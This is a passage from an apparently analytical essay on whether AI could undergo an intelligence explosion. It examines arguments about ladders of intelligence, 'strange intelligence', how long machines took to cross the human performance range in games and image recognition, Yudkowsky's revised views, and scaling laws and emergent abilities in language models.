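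Later events have supported Ngo's view of GPT-3. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT, built on a successor to GPT-3, was holding conversations with the public. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, reports that large AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

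She still holds the underlying point, because the systems still fail in ways that people don't. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that adding irrelevant details to simple word problems made every model they tested do substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people."

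Her best case for caution comes from radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously outdo them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Reading a scan is one task, but the job also requires seeing how tasks relate to one another and adapting when something changes. Bar-Hillel made the same complaint, and it has held up better than Dreyfus's. Progress since GPT-3 has been slower and more uneven than its promoters suggested, but it has happened without engineers first working out how to give a machine an infant's knowledge of the world. That is hard to reconcile with the view that narrow and general systems are unrelated.

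### A hierarchy of learning machines

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis tried to classify machines without defining intelligence. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), they sorted machines into seven levels by what they can learn. They claimed that machines at a lower level cannot learn functions that higher-level machines can, and that the ranking does not depend on computing power.

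A function here is a rule that assigns an output to each input, such as a name to each photograph of a face. A thermostat gets feedback from the temperature, but the feedback never changes how it responds to a given reading, so it learns no new function. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by applying rules that its programmers had written, and it could not have learned to recognize faces by playing more chess. A neural network can learn to recognize faces because training adjusts the strengths of its connections until its outputs match the examples.

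The table gives the 2019 levels, along with those of a revised version from 2024.

| Level | 2019 version | Example from 2019 | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | Thermostat | Basic automation |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | Deep Blue | Rule-based systems |
| 2 | Supervised learning | Face recognition | Supervised learning |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | AlphaGo, a Go program | Unsupervised learning |
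| 4 | Multiagent interactions | Teams of people and chess programs | Generative AI |
| 5 | Creative AI | None working | Reinforcement learning |
| 6 | Aspirational AI (machines that understand and are conscious) | None working | Human-machine interaction |
| 7 | | | Aspirational AI |

In 2019 Denning and Lewis thought AI was improving at levels 2 to 4 but not advancing toward levels 5 and 6. Creativity seemed to them to be a deeply social process that a machine might never manage on its own. They drew the "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable, and suggested that AI might reach its peak in supporting teams of people and machines.

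If the levels were real barriers, success at one would be weak evidence about the next, but the borders were doubtful from the start. In *Hierarchy of Learning* (2020), a letter to American Scientist, a reader suggested that an analog machine at level 0 might be able to carry out any rule-based system. The reader also saw nothing to stop machines below level 4 from taking input from many agents. AlphaGo crosses the borders too. Denning and Lewis wrote that it began with only the rules of Go, but the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned from records of human games, which is supervised learning, then improved by playing against itself. It also searched through possible moves, as Deep Blue had.

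Language models are a harder test. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and back-propagation, the algorithm Denning and Lewis described at level 2, adjusts the model's connections to make the right word more probable. The main difference from level 2 is that the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label them. Companies then train the model further, partly on people's judgments of its replies.

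In a column reposted as Eponymous Pickle's *Can Generative AI Bots Be Trusted* (2023), Denning presented the old hierarchy and called ChatGPT a major step forward in creative AI. By his account, ChatGPT had reached a level that was empty in 2019. Its method came from the lower half of the hierarchy and took about three years to reach that level.

Denning and Lewis published their revision in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2024. According to a blog summary, *An AI Learning Hierarchy*, generative AI now has its own level, reinforcement learning (learning by trying) ranks above it, and the creative level is gone. Denning and Lewis accept that a single machine can combine approaches, as modern chatbots do, but still hold that no machine built so far has any intelligence. They also write that all AI machines are Turing complete, meaning that each could run any program another computer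 can, given enough time and memory. If so, the levels show only which ways of training have suited which jobs, not that anything is uncomputable.

In 2019 they had given a separate reason, that general intelligence depends on social communities and interaction in language. That may be true, but it is less of an obstacle than it seemed, because language models learn from the written record of those communities.

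Skeptics can still find some support in the hierarchy, because people had to invent the learning machines that replaced rule-based ones. At least one large advance in AI therefore required a change of method, though Good's argument allows for such changes.

### Kelly's case against the ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that the grades form a sequence. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that the usual ranking of intelligence, which runs from small animals up to geniuses with machines about to pass them, repeats an old mistake about evolution. People once ranked species on a ladder that led up to humans, but biologists now draw a branching tree, on which bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have.

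Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has a measurement that would settle the order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks that minds are bundles of abilities, each with its own scale, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He expects machines to think differently from us, as an airplane flies differently from a bird.

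He is probably right that nobody can rank all minds in a single line, but one mind can still be above another. Suppose minds have only two abilities, and a person scores 5 on both. A machine that scores 9 and 2 is neither above nor below the person, but one that scores 7 and 8 is above, whatever weight anyone gives to each ability. The comparison works the same way with a thousand abilities, though a machine is less likely to come out ahead on all of them. Bostrom defines superintelligence in nearly this way, as a mind that far surpasses people in virtually all domains of interest, so his definition doesn't require a single ranking of all minds.

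Kelly's second argument is that engineers must accept trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialized machine. After two centuries of industry, he says, machines as a class can outdo people at any physical feat, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

The trade-off limits a general machine relative to specialized ones, but not relative to people, who face trade-offs of their own and have brains of fixed size. A general machine could lose to a specialized one at every task and still beat every human. The comparison with physical machines also depends on what counts as one machine. A crane and a sewing machine are awkward to combine, but a program can call on a thousand specialized programs within a second.

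Kelly imagines many possible minds that would be superior to ours in some way, including one like a human mind but faster, one that can clone itself exactly many times, and one that can create a greater mind that can create a greater one still. He offers the list as evidence of variety, but an enthusiast could argue that these three are enough, because many fast copies of a good researcher might start an intelligence explosion.

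### Strange intelligence

Philosophers have made a more careful case against the single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticize what they call the linear model, on which AI progresses from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
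2. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Any overall score therefore requires somebody to list the kinds of task and decide how much each one counts. There is no way to do this that isn't arbitrary.
4. One number could still be a fair summary if the abilities rose and fell together. Across species and machines, they often don't.
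5. So no system has a definite place on a line from less to more intelligent.

A made-up example shows how much the third step matters. Suppose a machine scores 90 for mathematics and 20 for handling objects, while a person scores 50 and 90. If the two skills count equally, the person wins by 70 to 55. If mathematics counts three times as much, the machine wins by 72.5 to 60. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that for any plausible measure of general intelligence, there is another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result. The fourth step is partly statistical, and researchers have tested it by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

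They draw three criticisms of the term "human-level" from this. The standard shifts, as when people stopped treating chess as a high point of intellect once machines had mastered it. The term is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. And it is arguably unprincipled, since it treats what humans happen to do well as the test of intelligence in general. People learn languages easily but have a tiny working memory, read slowly and soon forget. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

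A recent dispute illustrates the vagueness. According to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues, answered yes. They dismissed the objection that a general intelligence needs a body, writing that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a critic called this response poor and thought their charge of bias toward humans unfair. The disagreement is partly about which abilities ought to count, so better data on what the models can do would not settle it.

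Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest talking instead about familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it thinks like us, and AI is the strangest that people have met so far. It may combine superhuman insight with errors that almost no one would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant system," which surpasses people in some areas and falls far below them in others. Schneider observed that today's chatbots would have to get worse at many things to match a normal person.

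So a single test proves little in either direction. If an IQ test predicts people's other abilities, it does so because human abilities tend to go together, and a machine may pass without having the rest. A single absurd mistake is also poor evidence. Engineers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference but a program mislabels it. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. By this standard, the kiwi problem reveals a blind spot, and we would need many such failures of different kinds to infer a general lack of ability.

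The argument shows that no single ranking is uniquely correct. It gives less support to their prediction that people will probably keep some strengths that machines lack. The number of dimensions doesn't settle that outcome, which depends on what engineers build and what customers pay for.

Like Walsh, they point out that calling growth in intelligence exponential requires a unit of intelligence. Enthusiasts can avoid the problem, as Chalmers did, by talking about one ability. For example, a forecaster could plot how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard, and check whether that amount falls faster as machines take over the research. A strange intelligence might be very good at lowering that amount and still be very bad at other tasks, such as folding laundry.

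### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch agrees that the difference is one of kind, but he puts it below the human level. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that some systems improve gradually until a small change makes them universal. Tally marks and Roman numerals become unwieldy for large numbers. Digits whose value depends on their position can express any number, so no later notation can express more. Computers made a similar jump, since a universal computer can run any program.

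Deutsch thinks that people have made such a jump with explanations. He calls us universal explainers, meaning that we can come to understand anything that anyone can understand. If so, no mind could grasp things forever closed to us, as algebra is closed to a dog. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people could use computers to add to their own speed and memory. In his view, the hard problem is to find out how a program could create explanations at all, and making ordinary programs more capable does not bring us any closer to solving it.

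On Deutsch's view, subhuman and human-level AI are different problems, while human-level and superhuman AI are the same problem with more hardware. Many skeptics believe nearly the reverse. Deutsch's view implies that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive by watching subhuman programs improve, and that reaching superhuman AI afterward requires solving no new problem.

Kelly criticized people who infer from the theory of universal computation that silicon can do whatever a brain does. The theory says that all universal computers are equivalent if they have unlimited memory and time, and Kelly replies that real ones never do. His objection also applies to universal explainers, though he didn't aim it at them. Perhaps a person could in principle understand whatever a superintelligence understands, but if it took the person ten thousand years and the machine an afternoon, their shared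 universality would offer little reassurance. Chalmers gave Bringsjord a similar answer.

Deutsch's claim that subhuman and human-level AI differ in kind has become harder to defend. The solutions to long-standing mathematical problems that Mitchell mentions in The Yale Review look very much like new knowledge, and they came partly from AI systems that had improved gradually. A defender could reply that people also worked on those problems and may have supplied the creative part, but this reply weakens as people contribute less to such work.

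### Which arguments could stop an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires machines that can do AI research, and their improvements must come faster than new ideas get harder to find. An argument against such an explosion succeeds only if it undermines one of those conditions.

Besides attacking the idea of a ladder of intelligence, Kelly argues against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading everything published about them. That takes experiments, and their pace depends on the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run fast only because they leave things out. Kelly thinks that inventing new kinds of mind will also take experiments, data, and trial and error.

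This bears on claim (c). AI experiments run on computers and do not have to wait for cells to grow, so the delay should be shorter than in medicine. But large training runs are slow and expensive, and a machine that generates a thousand good ideas a day can't test them all. Finding out how much this matters requires measuring AI research, not just arguing about the nature of intelligence. Kelly himself expected AI to speed up discovery significantly, but not to make it instant.

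Kelly also reports asking Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each additional level takes an exponential increase in computation and algorithmic complexity. Kelly saw that this was almost the opposite of an explosion, since the effort grows exponentially while the results rise one level at a time. If this pattern still holds once machines do the research, progress will be steady at best.

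Kelly's remaining argument is weaker. He says that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit, and he asks why the limit couldn't be us. But by his own examples, calculators and search engines far surpass people in some respects, and squirrels do in one, so we are not the limit in those respects at least. Hutter also noted that an intelligence explosion doesn't need to be infinite.

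If AI research requires the common sense that Mitchell thinks machines lack, that lack could prevent an explosion. So far it looks more likely to delay one, because machines already do parts of the research despite their odd failures. The limit that Denning and Lewis proposed would matter more, because if machines can only ever assist people, human researchers will determine the speed of progress, much as the slowest part of a process did in Thorstad's argument. Their hierarchy doesn't establish that limit, but someone could defend it on other grounds. Deutsch's jump would delay the start of an explosion by an unknown time but wouldn't slow it once machines had made the jump.

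Strange intelligence makes an intelligence explosion harder to predict but no less likely. Schneider warned that people who expect AI to behave just like humans before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. A more useful milestone for forecasters is the point at which machines can do AI research without human help. Machines could reach it while still making mistakes that a child would avoid.

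## How long machines took to pass from beginner to champion

We can't tell from philosophical argument how much work separates a machine as capable as a dull person from one as capable as a genius. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it was very little. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he drew intelligence as a line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein crowded together near the left end and a long empty stretch to their right.

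Yudkowsky argued from anatomy that the distance between Einstein and the village idiot is "tiny, in the space of brain designs," because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. When he showed a diagram of this at a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

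The essay gives no dates, but many readers took it to imply some. Scott Alexander spelled out the implication in 2017 in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, for all anyone knew it might match an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein on January 2.

When the essay appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon pointed out in the comments that the line could represent either how much effort it takes to design a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. The human range looks narrow on the first scale, because evolution took far longer to separate people from chimpanzees than to separate one person from another, but it may be wide on the second. Yudkowsky called this a fair point but doubted that the two scales differed so much. He wrote that if a virus killed enough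 clever people to lower the whole distribution, the next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would otherwise have managed a McDonald's.

To forecast AI, we need the first scale as it applies to engineers, whose difficulties may be quite unlike evolution's. The most direct evidence is how long engineers have taken to get machines from beginner to champion.

### Five histories

The research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, looked at several tasks and dated when machines entered and left the human range, which runs from a beginner to the best person.

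| Task | First attempt to beginner | Machines reach beginner level | Machines reach the top | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts (checkers) | 4 or 5 years | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Chess | About 0 | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Under 19 years | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | About 0 | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | About 20 years |
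| ImageNet, labeling photographs | Over 14 years | 2012 | 2015 (one trained person) | 3 years |

Chess has the clearest measure of skill, the Elo rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes 800 as a beginner's rating and dates the first program at that level to 1957, based on an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. It puts the end of the crossing 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, stood at 2851. Ending the count at Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov would give 40 years, but winning one match doesn't show that a machine is stronger overall.

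The other dates are less certain. In draughts, the start date rests on accounts of a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which could beat novices and appeared on television in 1956. The end date is that of a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with cancer, and Chinook never won a match against him. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* calls its data somewhat unreliable.

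*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on experts' guesses about the strength of early programs, which rarely entered human tournaments. Grace chose 2017 as the year machines finished crossing that range because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player that May, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years, though its start and end dates are 20 years apart. The start date, 1998, comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0. He ranked about thirteenth on that year's circuit, so the machine had not yet passed the best player. AlphaStar also played StarCraft II, while the 1998 date is for the original game. How well AlphaStar compares with people depends partly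 on whether it may issue commands faster than a human hand can.

ImageNet is the exception, at three years, but its human range is the least certain. A program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the untrained level on a test that AI Impacts gave to five people, including its own staff, who got a median of 19 percent wrong. The trained level comes from one person, who practiced on several hundred images and then got 5.1 percent wrong. In 2015 a neural network got 4.5 percent wrong. Nobody labels photographs competitively, so a talented person who trained for years might do much better, in which case the crossing took longer than three years.

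In the four games, machines spent decades inside the human range and only a few years below it, except perhaps in Go. Yudkowsky's diagram, read as a timetable, would show roughly the reverse.

The chess record is awkward for skeptics too. The best programs gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the leading program reached 3558. Progress did not slow after programs passed Kasparov, as it should have if superhuman chess had been a new problem, but it did not speed up much either.

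Success at a single task is weak evidence of general ability, however. Even a program that beats everyone at chess counts as subhuman "narrow AI" on the linear model that Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize. A test can also overstate a machine's ability at the one skill it measures. According to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), people still recognized objects better than the models did in real-world use, more than eight years after the ImageNet result.

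### One method or several?

The dates alone don't show whether a single method improved slowly or a series of methods each stopped improving. This matters for claim (a), that the same method extends from one grade to the next.

Chess programs came closest to using a single method from beginner to champion. Most looked ahead through moves and replies, scored the resulting positions, and chose the move that led to the best one. Faster computers could look further ahead. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists the leading program for personal computers in each year, starting in 1984 with one rated 1631 on a 4 MHz processor. By 2005, a program on a 1,200 MHz processor had passed the best humans.

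*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates, from matches between old and new versions of the program Stockfish, that computing power explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress in computer chess and better algorithms explain the rest. Stockfish was already far above human level in the decade studied, so the shares may have been different as programs rose from beginner to champion. The better algorithms were mostly refinements of search, which claim (a) allows for, so chess supports the claim fairly well.

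A Go position offers far more possible moves than a chess position, and programmers had no good rule for scoring one, so the search that worked in chess left Go programs weak. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old. Progress sped up after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many games from a position, largely at random, and concentrates on the moves that win most often. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level within several years. They reached the top only when DeepMind added neural networks trained to evaluate positions and suggest moves.

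Progress in image recognition also depended on a new method. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 mislabeled at least a quarter of the images. In 2012 AlexNet, a type of neural network suited to images, mislabeled about 16 percent. That brought machines to the bottom of the human range, and deeper networks of the same general type crossed that range in three years.

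Progress sometimes needed a new idea, as skeptics say. In Go, new ideas came when programs were weak amateurs and again when they were strong ones, and in image recognition the idea came when programs were below the human range. None of these ideas came at a boundary between grades, and researchers did not need a different method in any of the three tasks to get from the level of the best person to just above it. Three narrow tasks can't establish a rule, but they count against the view that each grade is a separate problem.

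Go also shows that the time depends on whether one counts the years of research or only the program's training. People needed more than thirty years to find a method that could cross the human range. The version of AlphaGo from October 2017, which started with random moves and learned without any human games, crossed that range in less than three days of playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

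An enthusiast can accept all five histories and still expect an intelligence explosion, because they record how fast human researchers found and improved methods, and in an explosion machines would do that work. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* allows that self-improvement might greatly shorten the time machines take to cross the human range. It adds that the width of that range compared with the range below it should still be informative. If human researchers took ten times as long to get machines through the human range as through the range below it, self-improving machines may also take longer in the human range, even if they cross both quickly.

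### Why similar brains perform so differently

Yudkowsky was right that human brains are very similar, which makes it puzzling that machines have taken so long to get from a beginner's performance to a champion's.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, thought that the similar anatomy of human brains had misled people. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. If a slow car has a broken fuel tank, a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon, because the car already contains nearly all the design of a fast one. But an inventor whose own vehicle is almost as fast as the broken car may be two centuries from building a fast one. Similarly, a genius may have a better specimen of the ordinary human design rather than a better design. Grace also noted that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living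 person's, yet AI passed the level of the dead long ago and did not quickly reach the level of the living.

Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some parts of people's brains are likely to be broken, and people would vary in intelligence whether or not a better brain was easy to design. Grace concluded that the variation is very weak evidence of how hard the engineering is. The similarity of people's brains is therefore not a good reason to expect fast progress, but this argument gives no reason to expect slow progress either.

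Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and had used the history of Go to support it in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He changed his mind about that history after seeing Grace's data, and looked for an explanation. He thought mutations left too much unexplained, because they might account for the difference between an average person and Einstein, but the difference between a mouse and an average person should still be immeasurably larger.

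His second idea was that human brains are not built for tasks like chess. Suppose a powerful computer is locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. Its owner can make a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but the calculator will do only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. A chess beginner may be using the brain in this roundabout way, while a master has learned to use much more of its power. The worst human players would then be close to the worst possible players, which fits the finding that the first complete chess program already played like a beginner.

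On this theory, people should differ less at things brains evolved to do. ImageNet fits this, because even untrained people see very well, and much of what the trained annotator had to learn was the list of categories. Alexander's counterexample was driving. It depends on recognizing objects and moving among them, which brains evolved to do, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

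A third explanation is that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. A self-driving car, for example, had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but it coped badly with ice or animals in the road. Its overall performance fell within the human range, although almost none of its individual skills did. Alexander accepted that this happens but was surprised that the average fell within that range so often.

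A Slate Star Codex reader reasonably replied that people compare themselves with machines only where both have a chance. Nobody holds a contest between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets. In arithmetic, electronic computers were faster than the quickest human calculators almost from the start. AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples are board games, and that it had not looked closely enough at arithmetic or poker to include them, so its list probably overstates how long machines typically take to pass from beginner to champion.

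Alexander thought the best explanation was that the human range really is wide. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reached the chimpanzee's level after five years and continued at the same rate would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's, including more than 37 years to get there from the village idiot's.

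Those scores are invented, and the measurements he found were inconclusive. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from chimpanzee to human is therefore larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee in absolute terms (5 against 2) but smaller as a ratio (threefold against fivefold). Records of achievement give the idea more support. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones. It also cites a year of the Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100. But such differences reflect training and temperament as well as intelligence.

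A wide human range supports two opposite forecasts. If AI improves steadily, it will take a long time to cross the range in science or politics, as it did in chess. But evolution produced that range in a short time by evolutionary standards, so intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He admitted that this did not match AI as he knew it, because improving a chess program or self-driving car still took a lot of work.

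### Yudkowsky's revision

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the "tiny gap" chart was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism," but played down the mistake. He said that crossing the gap had so far taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history (about five years), and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He added that he had won a clear bet with his peers on the matter, apparently one about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

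People who followed the debate disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some were puzzled, because they had taken the diagram's point to be the enormous room above Einstein, and no recent AI system shows how much room there is. Yudkowsky answered that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein," and had not been talking about the space above. That reading seems right, since the essay is mostly about minds far beyond Einstein's, and his mistake about timing doesn't imply that he was wrong about them.

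Others thought Yudkowsky had conceded too little. In an earlier debate with Robin Hanson, he had predicted a jump in ability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades." Alexander once illustrated a sudden takeoff with an AI that was as smart as a cow on January 1 and had proved the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. Five years is very slow compared with these forecasts. Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that the jump was supposed to come from AI that improves itself, and that people were still doing most of the research in those five years. The reply is fair, but making it means giving up the argument from similar brains, which implied that AI would cross the human range quickly no matter who did the research.

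A more interesting defense is that language models are a special case because they learn by imitating people. The internet holds an enormous amount of writing by ordinary people, so a single training run can take a model from nothing to something like an ordinary person's level. Very little of that writing is by geniuses, so further progress is slower and needs new data and new research. If so, language models stay in the human range for a long time because of their training data, and a machine of another design might still cross it very quickly.

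Chess is evidence against part of this defense, because chess programs did not learn by imitating people and still took 49 years to go from beginner to champion. A later version of AlphaGo supports another part, since it learned from its own play and went from random moves to superhuman Go in one run. Critics also doubt the premise, because language models have kept improving at a steady rate on several measures since researchers stopped relying mainly on imitation.

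A related suggestion is that language models make up for modest intelligence with vast knowledge. A person, for example, improves at chess far more from a thousand games than a program does. If so, small differences between brains could still separate an average person from a genius, even though models improve slowly by accumulating knowledge. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* concludes, as enthusiasts do, that in some designs small changes near the level of genius could bring large gains in intelligence. Because the argument relies on the example of human brains, it is open to Grace's objection that a genius may simply have fewer broken parts.

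Mathematics is a more recent case. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, three years after the company had called its models good at grade-school mathematics. Mukunda is skeptical of extending the trend, arguing that the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more. The mathematician Lin Lin (2026) writes in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* that machines now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived, though many scientists in experimental fields feel very differently about how close superintelligence is.

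As with the games, how long this crossing took depends on the starting date. It took about sixty years counting from STUDENT, the algebra program of the 1960s, but it makes more sense to time the method that succeeded. If language models reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o in May 2024, as Yudkowsky suggested, then AI took two and a half years to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis, which is much longer than a day or a month but much less time than it needed in chess.

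AI may improve unusually quickly in mathematics because a computer can check proofs. A model can practice on problems and learn from whether it succeeded, as a Go program learns from whether it won. Biology and management rarely offer such quick feedback, so a fast rise from beginner to champion in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will rise as fast in those fields.

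## Whether more of the same training reaches the next grade

Progress in Go and image recognition came from both larger versions of existing methods and new methods. For a cleaner test of claim (a), that the same method extends, researchers train a series of language models in the same way, giving each one more computing power, text and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) than the last, and check what the bigger ones can do.

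### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured the loss, or prediction error, of models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large sample of text. Loss fell smoothly as the models grew, by about 5 percent with each doubling of the parameters, provided there was enough text. The proportions of the network hardly mattered if its total size stayed the same.

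In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. They re-estimated the constants from 240 of the data points:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The first term, 1.8172, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

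Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built from its results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, about 20 per parameter. The formula gives it a loss of 1.974. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens takes about 100 times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.886. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right token then rises from 13.9 percent to 15.2 percent. Under the formula, no model of this kind could exceed 16.2 percent.

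Nobody knows how much ability a model gains when a hundredfold increase in computing power cuts its error by 4 percent. The return looks very poor, and it resembles the pattern Thorstad described, in which exponential inputs bring linear gains. But a large gain in a rarely used skill can barely change the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a model that acquires it raises its probability for the right token there from 1 percent to 90 percent. Its average loss falls by only 0.00045, about a two-hundredth of the improvement in the Chinchilla example. Loss could therefore fall as predicted whether or not the model acquired that skill.

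The formula is also only a summary of past experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models because their slope can differ from one range to another.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which small models did no better than chance at a task and large ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. GPT-3, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers until it reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of 57 school and professional subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially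 better.

Their strongest example for claim (a) is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which kept GPT-3's general design, also scored at chance with 62 billion parameters but did clearly better with 540 billion. A bigger model was enough, though informed people had thought the problem needed a new method.

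Wei and colleagues cautioned that better training data can lower the scale at which an ability emerges. They listed dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of the time did no better than chance, and called these prime candidates for future emergence.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L. So p can rise smoothly while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

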